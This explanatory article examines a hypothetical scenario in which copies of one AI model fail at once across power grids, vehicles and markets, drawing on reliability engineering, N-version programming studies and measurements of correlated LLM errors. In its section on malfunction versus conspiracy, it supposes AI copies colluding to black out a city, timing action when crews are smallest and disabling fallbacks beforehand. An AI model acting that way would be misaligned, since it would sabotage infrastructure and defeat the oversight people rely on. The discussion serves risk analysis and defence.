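# Simultaneous failure of one AI system's copies across critical infrastructure during a fast takeoff

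## The scenario and the terms needed to follow it

The simultaneous failure of one AI system's copies across critical infrastructure is a hypothetical disaster from the literature on AI risk. Critical infrastructure means the services whose interruption quickly endangers life or the economy, such as power, transport, communications and payments. The scenario takes place during a fast takeoff, a rise in AI capability from roughly human level to far beyond it within days to months. One AI model has come to run several of these services. Thousands of its copies balance supply and demand on the electricity grid, thousands more drive cars and lorries, and others trade on the financial markets. Every copy has the same undiscovered defect. Then a single event, perhaps a software update or a date that the program handles wrongly, triggers the defect in all of them. Within minutes the grid controllers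 stop issuing commands, vehicles halt in their lanes or fail to brake, and the trading programs send the exchanges a stream of senseless orders. The standby controllers run the same model, so they fail as well.

No such event has occurred, but each of its elements is familiar on its own. Nuclear engineers study identical controllers that fail together, financial regulators worry about firms that all depend on one supplier, and AI researchers argue over how quickly a self-improving machine could outgrow human control.

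### The AI that halts

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) contains the clearest early statement of this scenario. The paper catalogues several dozen ways AI could kill everyone or end civilisation, and sorts them by how powerful the AI has become. The lowest level covers the narrow systems of the time. The next is a "young AI", which is slightly beyond human level and already improving itself. The highest is a mature AI that has taken control of the Earth.

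Joint failure starts with the one AI in charge. If it halts, they write, all the systems it controls will stop working, and these may include critical infrastructure, brain implants and the defences against other AIs. Worse, in their view, some of its robots could carry on without central supervision and develop dangerous behaviour, and unsupervised military drones could start wars. The danger also grows as the AI becomes more advanced, because more depends on it.

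Turchin and Denkenberger write that late-stage halting "seems to be a low-probability event", but they give no numerical estimate. They hope that a superhuman AI would design a way to recover from most bugs, such as a "safe mode". They include the scenario because other writers had neglected it and because they expect bugs in such a complex system to be very hard to find.

Turchin and Denkenberger's low estimate is for a halt *after* the AI has won, so it does not apply to the present scenario. The scenario takes place roughly in the period they expect to be the most dangerous, from the first self-improving AI to the moment when an AI, or a group of them, reaches global power. But most of what they fear from a young AI is deliberate, such as hiding, fighting rivals or provoking a war, so their alarm does not apply here either. They do mention one accidental halt during the takeoff. An AI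 that improves itself by rewriting its own code has to stop the old version and start the new one, and the changeover can go wrong.

They call the AI in charge a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. Either a superintelligent machine or a democratic world republic could be a singleton.

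A singleton's parts need not be identical. Bostrom allows that a singleton might contain an enormous variety of independent agents, and that a superintelligent one might deliberately increase its internal diversity. Conversely, a company whose model runs every power grid in the world would not be a singleton if governments could still cancel its contracts. The scenario of failing copies requires only that one model be in widespread use, but a singleton would also remove the possibility of outside help. Bostrom points out that a failing state in a divided world has neighbours that can intervene, take in its emigrants or show it a better way of doing things, whereas a singleton would have no neighbours to help it.

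### Copies, flaws and triggers

A model is an AI program whose behaviour comes from training, an automatic process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program performs well. A copy is one running instance of a model. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes copies of present systems such as Claude and ChatGPT as having separate contexts, so that each works from its own material, and no shared memory. Many exist only long enough to do one subtask, without knowing where it fits in the larger job. Two copies of a model therefore have the same weights but may receive different inputs and instructions, and may make different choices where the program picks among possible outputs at random.

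A shared flaw is a defect present in every copy. It can be in the code, the training or the specification, which describes what the system should do. A trigger is the input, date, update or event that makes the flaw produce a failure. Suppose a grid model forecasts demand badly on 29 February because its training data contained no leap year. Every copy has the flaw from release, but none fails until the leap day, when they all fail at once because they use the same calendar. If the trigger were instead a rare fault in one make of electrical transformer, the copies would fail at different times and places over several years, and engineers would probably find the flaw after the first few failures.

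Reliability engineers call the leap-day pattern a common-cause failure. Several components fail from one cause, so spares give less protection than they would if they failed independently. A publication by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on digital control systems in nuclear plants distinguishes the fault from its trigger. It defines a common-cause failure as the concurrent failure of two or more components because "a single specific event" has triggered one systematic fault, or several causally related ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2024), in guidance on the same kind of equipment, adds that the affected systems are usually identical, and that a hidden design defect can go undetected through verification and testing until some unexpected stress or plant condition triggers it in all the redundant parts.

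Suppose, for illustration, that each of three controllers fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, meaning that one controller's failure doesn't affect the chance of another's, all three will fail on the same day about once in a billion days, or once in 2.7 million years. But if one in ten of each controller's failures comes from a flaw that all three share, and the trigger reaches all three, they will fail together about once in ten thousand days, or every 27 years. Adding a fourth identical controller would hardly change that figure, because it would have the same flaw.

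It is uncertain how well the nuclear concept of common-cause failure fits AI copies, even though the same term is used for both. Two conventional controllers with the same software and the same readings will normally do the same thing, but two copies of an AI model may not, because their contexts and random choices differ. A trigger that reaches every copy may therefore cause only some of them to fail, and the share that fails has to be measured.

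Common-cause failure also differs from a cascade, though the two get confused. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes a common weakness that makes several services fail under similar conditions from a disruption in one service that contributes to failure in another. Both can happen together, as when the same flaw takes down the grid and the traffic system, and the blackout then stops the trains too. But several services failing at about the same time does not show that there was a cascade.

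The other pattern is a literal single point of failure, in which one central computer breaks and everything that depends on it stops. Turchin and Denkenberger's halting AI could fail this way, since one of their examples is a highly centralised AI whose critical central computer suffers a hardware error. A second computer in another city would guard against that, but not against a flaw in the model, because both computers would run the same model.

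### Malfunction or conspiracy

"All the copies fail at once" can describe two different events. In the first, the copies malfunction, and no person or machine intends the result. In the second, the copies work properly but pursue goals their makers did not want, and they deliberately act together, for example by blacking out a city because a blackout serves those goals. Turchin and Denkenberger put the two in separate columns of their classification. At the singleton stage, their example of an AI's errors and bugs is an AI that halts, and their example of a non-aligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human values, is the "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligence fixated on making paperclips.

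At least one developer, Anthropic, plans for both accidental and coordinated failure. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. One reason it gives for caution is that Claude operates at scale, so errors can "be duplicated across conversations" and become harder to correct. It also asks Claude not to collude with other copies of Claude in unsafe behaviour, and to report such behaviour to the appropriate humans. These passages suggest that Anthropic takes both possibilities seriously, but they are not evidence of how likely either one is. A rule against collusion doesn't protect against duplicated error, because copies can make the same mistake without coordinating, and a copy with the same blind spot is unlikely to notice the mistake.

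The difference between a malfunction and deliberate action matters most for defence. A malfunction happens whenever its trigger occurs, and a crashed copy does not resist being replaced. The fallback, meaning a simpler controller or a human crew that takes over, only has to work without interference. Copies that act on purpose could wait until the crew is smallest or disable the fallback beforehand. A successful drill is therefore good evidence that the fallback would protect against a malfunction, but much weaker evidence that it would protect against sabotage.

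Some borderline cases also count as accidents. Wrong goals can be a shared flaw, since training puts them into every copy, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a badly specified objective can produce dangerous behaviour without malevolence. Suppose training rewarded grid copies only for keeping the frequency steady, and in a cold spell each copy separately cuts off whole districts to do so. This is an accident because the copies are not acting together and none of them planned the joint blackout, even though each is pursuing a wrong goal. An outage that human attackers cause by feeding every copy an input that makes it crash is also an accident in this sense, because the copies only malfunction, even though the attackers act on purpose.

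### Three claims that need separate support

The scenario assumes that copies of one AI system run across critical infrastructure, that they fail together, and that takeoff is fast. Any one of these assumptions could be true while the other two are false.

An AI system can be widely deployed without a fast takeoff, and three successive international reviews of AI safety have raised concerns about wide deployment of existing general-purpose AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that bugs in the dominant models "could cause simultaneous failures" across interdependent sectors. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) named finance and healthcare among the exposed sectors and found little research on predicting or mitigating such failures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a small number of models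 now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other domains, and a fault in one model can reach every application that depends on it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) similarly says that when a widely used model fails, every financial firm that relies on it is affected at once.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for businesses' access to large language models by late 2025. That is a high concentration, but it does not mean one system runs everywhere. There are still three suppliers, and a share of the business market is not a share of the world's grid controllers. Wide use also does not imply joint failure. If a million copies each made rare, unrelated mistakes, the service as a whole could be very reliable. The paper predicts that the mistakes will be related, because similar models inherit the same blind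 spots, and that the shared mistakes of a few systems will replace the scattered mistakes of many human decision-makers. Market shares cannot establish this prediction, because it is about how models err.

Joint failure can happen without a takeoff and without one system being used everywhere. The NRC worries about it even within a single power station. It may not require copies either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways.

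A fast takeoff could happen without involving infrastructure. Its usual cause is a self-improving system, an AI that designs, trains or modifies its own successors, and it might do all of this in a laboratory before anyone connected it to a grid. A fast takeoff also doesn't guarantee a single winner. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that discussions of "hard" (fast) takeoff tend to combine how long the process lasts with how many AI projects are competing, and they define it by speed alone. They roughly guess that about a hundred teams were working toward general AI, all within two years of one another. If the teams were evenly spaced, they would succeed about seven days apart, possibly too little time for the leader to gain a decisive advantage, and several takeoffs would run at once. The guess dates from the late 2010s, and the even spacing is an assumption. But if several takeoffs did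 overlap, rival systems might well divide the infrastructure among them, and a flaw in one would leave the others running.

The full scenario is therefore no more probable than its least probable part. For example, if wide deployment had a 50% chance, joint failure a 50% chance given wide deployment, and fast takeoff a 50% chance given both, the chance of all three would be one in eight. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. The conditions matter because a takeoff that drove out competing systems and shortened the time for testing would make the other two claims more likely. Multiplying three estimates made separately could therefore give too low a figure. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for a separate argument at each step of any path to catastrophe, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest.

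Turchin and Denkenberger count an event as a catastrophe only if it ends civilisation or the human species. Not every infrastructure failure would be that severe, though a reader can easily assume so. For Sienicki and Sienicki, the harm depends on which functions fail, for how long, and what alternatives remain. Even a very widespread failure would not by itself show that people could not recover.

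## How one AI system could come to run grids, vehicles and markets

Power companies, carmakers and trading firms buy their equipment separately and under different rules, so something would have to lead all three to use the same model. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave five reasons to expect advanced AI systems to be closely alike. Hubinger did not assume a fast takeoff, and thought it quite plausible that the systems would be alike even if many organisations developed them slowly.

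### Five reasons to expect similar systems

Hubinger's first reason is that training an advanced model will cost far more than running it, so whoever has paid for the training can afford many copies. Adapting the model to a new job by fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples of that job, is also much cheaper than starting again. If training cost $1 billion and fine-tuning $1 million, a developer could adapt one model to a thousand jobs for the price of training a second model. Many users of general-purpose models get them this way in 2026. But the argument is weak where a small model is good enough. A utility can cheaply train a program on its own records to forecast tomorrow's demand, and it doesn't need to share that program.

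The same costs favour buying AI over building it. Hubinger argues that most organisations will license the first advanced AI from its developer instead of training a competitor. The business market for large language models (LLMs, which learn mainly from text) partly fits this prediction, though three companies share most of it.

Some organisations will build their own anyway, for example a government that distrusts another country's AI. Hubinger expects them to imitate, because a failed training run wastes so much money that it is safest to repeat what worked. The leading laboratories of 2026 already use much the same method. They train a large neural network to predict text, then train it further with human feedback and on tasks whose answers a computer can check. But each laboratory trains its own weights, so their models are not copies of one another.

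The fourth reason is that developers will use the first advanced AI to help build the next, or will fine-tune it into the next, so the new system will inherit the old one's properties. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that these properties need not persist, because developers who discover a problem can correct it. Hubinger replied that organisations often copy what others have done even after it has shown safety problems. Developers will probably repair a flaw that has already caused trouble, but they can pass on an undiscovered one through several generations.

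Finally, Hubinger expects latecomers to matter little, because by the time smaller and less careful organisations match the first advanced AI, the leaders will be far ahead. He was considering threats to human survival, where only the most capable systems matter, but a substation controller only has to be good enough for its job. Companies in 2026 readily use cheap models that are some months behind the best, so latecomers can add variety even if they never catch up.

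### Similar in what respect?

Shah's main reply was that one cannot call systems similar or different without saying in what respect. Shah expected them to share algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning data. On this reading, Hubinger's argument is missing a step. Cost, licensing and imitation make similar algorithms likely, and inheritance suggests that systems will stay similarly aligned if they already pursue their makers' intentions to a similar degree. But similar algorithms need not produce similar alignment, because alignment may depend heavily on fine-tuning, and developers fine-tune for very different tasks. Shah did expect most systems to end up similarly aligned, but because people would work to make them so.

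Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters less once a model is general enough to do every task its users need, because it then only selects the task they want. If the model is pursuing some other objective, selecting a task will not change that. Shah asked whether this already applied to GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, or only to later systems with objectives of their own. Hubinger thought the second was about right, but was quite uncertain.

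The two were arguing about alignment, but the distinction applies to any shared flaw. A flaw in the base model, the general model that developers adapt for each use, could survive fine-tuning and reach the grid, the cars and the markets. A flaw introduced by a power company's own data would affect only the grid. In *A large language model for advanced power dispatch*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned an LLM on data from various sources to create GAIA, an assistant designed to help grid operators monitor the grid, adjust its operation and restart it after a blackout. GAIA might still have any flaws of the original LLM, along with any that the new data introduced.

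Shah's description fits the products of 2026 better, because many of them are versions of a few base models, each adapted differently. Hubinger's claim could still be right, since it was about more capable systems. Only tests can show whether a flaw survives adaptation and how much the errors of separately trained models overlap.

### Power grids: mostly advice

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and partners in five other countries, describes where AI is used in industrial control. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. Closest to the equipment, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state. Above them, predictive models analyze sensor data and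 warn operators of problems. LLMs are typically used in business offices, where they may work on data exported from the control network. The agencies conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", and they advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. The guidance shows what the agencies consider normal and prudent, but it doesn't survey what utilities have installed.

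Grid operators' own documents also describe AI as an aid to human decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as a source of real-time insights and recommendations for the people who decide. California's operator has gone further by using an LLM in its daily work. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a 2025 pilot of a tool that checks requests to take power lines and generators out of service for maintenance. The tool uses an LLM of the kind behind ChatGPT, which looks up past requests and operating procedures before it answers. It makes suggestions, and the operators make the final decision.

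The tool was in regular use by mid-2026, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026). Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which supplies the tool, and so has an interest in its success. Each night it analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, before the reviewers start work. The reviewers still have final authority and can see the evidence behind each recommendation. But if they are busy and stop checking the recommendations, the tool can end up in control without anyone having decided that it should be. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely on AI may overlook safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

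The US Department of Energy is funding more ambitious AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, Larson reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). However, Choi (2026) calls the human operator the "brain of the grid" in *Control Room of the Future*, a US national laboratory's presentation of an AI tool for handling alarms.

Regulators are only beginning to find out what AI utilities have installed. New York has begun an inquiry covering gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The utilities must now report their AI use twice a year and state what kind of model each use involves, such as classical machine learning or generative AI (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). The uses mentioned in that article are inspections,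 outage management and customer service. The kind of model alone would not show whether two utilities depend on the same base model.

The strongest example of one AI model being used across much of a grid is in China. State Grid, the state company that supplies most of the country, has built its own trillion-parameter model, Guangming, and installed it at headquarters and in 27 provincial-level subsidiaries. ChinaNews' *State Grid's 'AI + Guangming Foundation Model'* (2025) lists more than 600 uses across six areas of business, including grid operation. In Shanghai, the system can also control customers' equipment within seconds, for example to help balance supply and demand. However, the account is promotional, and most of the 600 uses may not involve switching power on or off.

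Chinese dispatchers, the staff who direct power around the grid, still seem to make most decisions themselves. In the city of Jiaxing, State Grid's local company calls its Qihang system a "virtual chief dispatcher", but China Daily (2025) describes it as an auxiliary decision-making system. When a typhoon tripped part of the network in July 2025, a human dispatcher dealt with the fault with Qihang's help. Gao Hongchao is a scientist on China's national project for virtual power plants, which coordinate many small energy sources and users as if they were one plant. He told Dialogue Earth (*How far can AI improve China's power grid?*) that the grid mostly uses AI to assist decisions because current law cannot assign responsibility for AI errors. AI has gone further in controlling electricity demand. In Shenzhen, it helped reduce peak load more than 150 times between 2023 and 2025.

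LLMs that dispatch power by themselves are still mostly a research subject. *Large Language Model-based Power Dispatch Agent* (2026) discusses their potential applications and unsolved challenges. AI may change physical work on the grid sooner. State Grid has set aside 6.8 billion yuan, about $1 billion, for AI-enabled robots in 2026, and Yang reported in the South China Morning Post that the robots would inspect substations and maintain high-voltage lines.

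### Driving and trading: control by specialised systems

Driving software has moved further from advice to control. Waymo, a self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, carries passengers in several US cities with nobody at the wheel. Its cars can request guidance from a remote worker in confusing situations, but Waymo says the on-board system stays in control throughout. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in China. Many more cars have software that steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there, because its Autopilot software did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla's remedy for all of them was one software update sent over the internet.

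Automated cars use specialised driving systems. Cars of the same make and generation largely run the same software, so a single fleet can be almost completely uniform. Several companies compete across the wider market, but carmakers also share suppliers. Mobileye sells driver-assistance chips and software to many brands, and Nvidia sells driving computers to several. Researchers have begun to test general models for driving. In 2024 Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general-purpose Gemini. It could process only a few camera frames at a time and did not use the laser sensors that Waymo's taxis rely on.

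Trading programs have placed their own orders for much longer. They place a large share of orders on US stock exchanges without a person approving each one. Most are specialised, and the fastest react within millionths of a second, far faster than an LLM can. Firms use LLMs more for research, reading news and writing code.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulators, surveyed the wider industry in 2024. Three quarters of firms used AI, but only 2% of the uses they reported made decisions with full autonomy. General-purpose foundation models accounted for 17% of uses. The 2% figure leaves out many automated trading programs, because they follow fixed rules that firms do not count as AI. The survey also covered insurers and retail banks, and adoption may have grown in the two years since.

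In the same survey, outside companies provided about a third of financial firms' AI uses. The three most common suppliers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Firms thus shared computing facilities more than they shared models. Traders also have a reason to keep their strategies different, since a strategy usually earns less once competitors adopt it.

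### How close this comes to one system

Alphabet may be the closest to a common supplier across all three industries. It owns Waymo, which runs self-driving cars, and in 2021 it agreed to move the technology of CME Group, a large US futures exchange, to Google's cloud. In 2025 it began working with PJM, the largest US grid operator, on AI tools that speed up applications to connect new power plants. But these are three different products. Alphabet's model drives the cars, its cloud hosts an exchange on which other firms trade, and the tools for PJM help with planning. A cloud outage could disrupt several customers at once, but this would be the failure of one shared service rather than of many copies of an AI system.

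Shared models can also be hard to detect. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that equipment makers increasingly build AI into their devices, including models that predict changes in grid frequency. The agencies advise owners to demand a list of software components and to ask where the vendor hosts its models. Without that information, two utilities that buy from different manufacturers might not know they depend on the same base model.

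Open-weight models, which anyone may download, make this more likely. Businesses have widely adopted a few of them. According to Khuhro, the US Electric Power Research Institute is exploring their use on grid operators' own premises, where no outside connection is acceptable. A downloaded copy keeps working when the developer's servers fail, and it doesn't automatically receive a faulty update. But every organisation that downloads the same version gets the same flaws, and fixes may reach them at different times or never.

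However, several laboratories offer leading models of similar strength, so customers in different industries have a real choice. China is also developing more than one system for its grids. China Southern Power Grid (2026) has an AI agent for planning local networks that is separate from State Grid's Guangming. According to Dialogue Earth, the government wants at least five specialised LLMs in the energy sector by 2027.

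Industrial equipment adds even more variety. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe sites with many suppliers, proprietary data formats and old machines that are hard to connect to AI. An AI system may also be too slow for real-time control or fail to meet safety certification standards. California's grid operator puts each proposed use of AI through testing, review and executive approval. Such obstacles slow the spread of any one model, and some researchers expect institutions like these to determine how fast AI is adopted, however capable the models become.

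No general system is therefore close to controlling all three industries today. LLMs on the grid mostly make suggestions, while the systems that drive cars and place trades are largely specialised and come from competing companies. For one system to run all three, operators would have to hand control to general models, and the three industries would have to come to use the same base model. Regulators and staff would probably notice the first change, since it would alter who or what is in control. The second could go unnoticed, because it could happen through ordinary purchases by companies that have no reason to check whether they share a supplier.

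## How often copies, and different models, fail together

Even if power companies, carmakers and trading firms shared one base model, the danger would depend on how often its copies failed at the same time. Reliability engineers have formulas for this, and several research teams have measured how much AI models' mistakes overlap.

### From independent to identical controllers

Suppose each of n controllers fails on a given day with probability p. If the failures are independent, all n fail on the same day with probability pⁿ. If the controllers are identical, receive the same input, and always respond to it in the same way, then when one fails, they all fail. The probability that all n fail is then p, however many there are.

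Real equipment usually lies somewhere between these extremes. Engineers often describe where it lies with the beta-factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the components at once. The probability that all n fail is then roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

In the earlier example of three controllers, p was one in a thousand and β was 0.1, so nearly all of the total came from the first term, βp. Adding controllers shrinks only the second term, so the total cannot fall below βp.

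For hardware, engineers commonly set β, the fraction of a component's failures that have a common cause, at a few per cent, because most worn relays and broken sensors fail separately. Software does not wear out, and for failures that come from a shared flaw, β is 1 whenever the trigger reaches all the copies and they respond alike. The beta-factor model also cannot represent partial failures, because in it a common cause disables every component or none, whereas a trigger might defeat 300 of a thousand AI copies.

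### Inputs that are hard for everyone

An obvious remedy is to use different programs instead of copies. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and accepts the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that N versions cost about N times as much as one, a major obstacle until language models made code cheap to write.

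Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a model of why such versions can fail together even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version fails on input x, where the version is a random pick from all those that programmers might write. For an easy input θ is close to zero, and for a confusing borderline case it may be high. Because the teams work separately, two versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs the system will meet, this gives

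E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and Var, the variance, measures how much θ differs between inputs. The term (E[θ])² is how often separately written versions would fail together if their failures were independent. Because a variance is never negative, the versions fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose θ is 0.1 on one input in 1,000 and zero on all the others. Each version then fails with probability 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001. Two versions both fail with probability 0.001 × 0.1², or 0.00001, which is 1,000 times the 0.00000001 expected if their failures were independent. The probability is higher because versions fail only on the hard inputs, so when one fails, the other has a 10% chance of failing too.

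| Each controller fails on 1 input in 10,000 | Two controllers both fail | A majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies, same input, same response | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Separately built versions, same hard inputs | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 36,000 |
| Independent failures | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 33 million |

In this example, separate versions are therefore better than copies, but far worse than they would be if they failed independently. Voting can even increase failures. If θ were 0.8 on the hard inputs, a majority of three versions would fail on about 90% of them, compared with 80% for a single version. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition that must hold for several versions to be better than one.

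Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If a version built with method A fails on a given input with probability θ_A, and one built with method B fails with probability θ_B, the covariance of θ_A and θ_B replaces the variance. It measures whether the two probabilities tend to be high on the same inputs. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. Two AI models that different companies have trained in much the same way seem closer to two teams using one method.

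### Twenty-seven students and 48 AI-written programs

The classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

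Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Drawing the programs from two universities did not prevent this, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

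Many of the shared faults were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but more than one program failed because of it on only eight tests, so programs can share a mistake without often failing together. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

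Knight and Leveson advised against relying on N-version programming where lives are at stake until there was more evidence. They concluded that it may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that it never works, and they did not know whether their result would hold for other programs. Some supporters of the method objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the experiment. Further analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared faults.

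Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of the students. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model write, run and correct code by itself. The team tried 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed in the main series of a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

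That is 3.7 times the number expected if failures were independent, compared with about ten times for the students. The lower ratio doesn't show that the agents were more diverse, because pairs that include one very unreliable program, which failed 10,469 times, account for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. The excess was much larger within a single programming language. The 13 Pascal programs failed together on 419 tests, where independence predicts fewer than three.

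Most of the faulty programs made mistakes in the same two conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a triangle with an obtuse angle. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents where both failed at least once, the two programs failed exactly the same tests.

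Voting among different programs still reduced failures, though a vote among three copies of the same fixed program would not have. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 sets of three programs and found that a majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. About 68% of the sets never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Most of the drop in the average came from outvoting the one very bad program, because the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures each. The worst sets still failed 419 times, which matches the number of joint failures within each language and suggests that most programs in those sets shared one mistake.

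*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. That 44% figure was almost the same for three programs, but it fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request mattered much less than changing the model.

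The single-model result is the closest of these to the case of AI copies. Several attempts by the same model differ enough for voting to help, but they differ less than attempts by different models.

### Shared errors in the models' own answers

An AI controller would make decisions itself instead of writing a program to make them, so it also matters how much models' answers overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one public leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give a third. On another leaderboard they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models,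 even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if their errors are independent. In its basic form, the measure is

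(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the score would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this score by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

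If the trend continues, each model will fail less often as AI improves, but a larger share of the remaining failures will be common to different models. Incorrect answer keys may explain part of this trend. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake, and the best models do this most often. Researchers have found such errors in MMLU, the test that supplied the questions for both of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards.

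*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a still closer match in forecasting. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But the measure can exaggerate the similarity. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors are identical each time, even though they share no particular misconception.

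### What a correlation means for joint failure

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, connect correlation to the probability that two models are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ,

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate at which both models would fail together if their errors were independent, and the second is the amount that correlation adds. The total cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates. For example, models with error rates of 10% and 5% fail together 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if their errors overlap completely.

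If the two error rates are equal, the formula becomes p² + ρp(1 − p). This has the same form as Eckhardt and Lee's result, with ρp(1 − p) in place of the variance. When failures are rare, even a weak correlation can make joint failures much more likely. In the worked example above, the correlation was only about 0.1, but the two versions failed together 1,000 times as often as independent ones would. With error rates of 10%, a correlation of 0.3 raises the probability of a joint error from 1% to 3.7%. With error rates of one in 10,000, the same correlation raises it from one in 100 million to about one in 33,000, a 3,000-fold increase.

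Using models from different developers reduces the correlation only modestly. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true, using simple classifiers called probes to read the judgements from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly. At these high error rates, about half of the joint errors would occur even without correlation. For controllers that rarely fail, nearly all joint failures would come from correlation, so the same reduction in correlation would cut them by about 28%, which would be useful but would leave the controllers far from independent.

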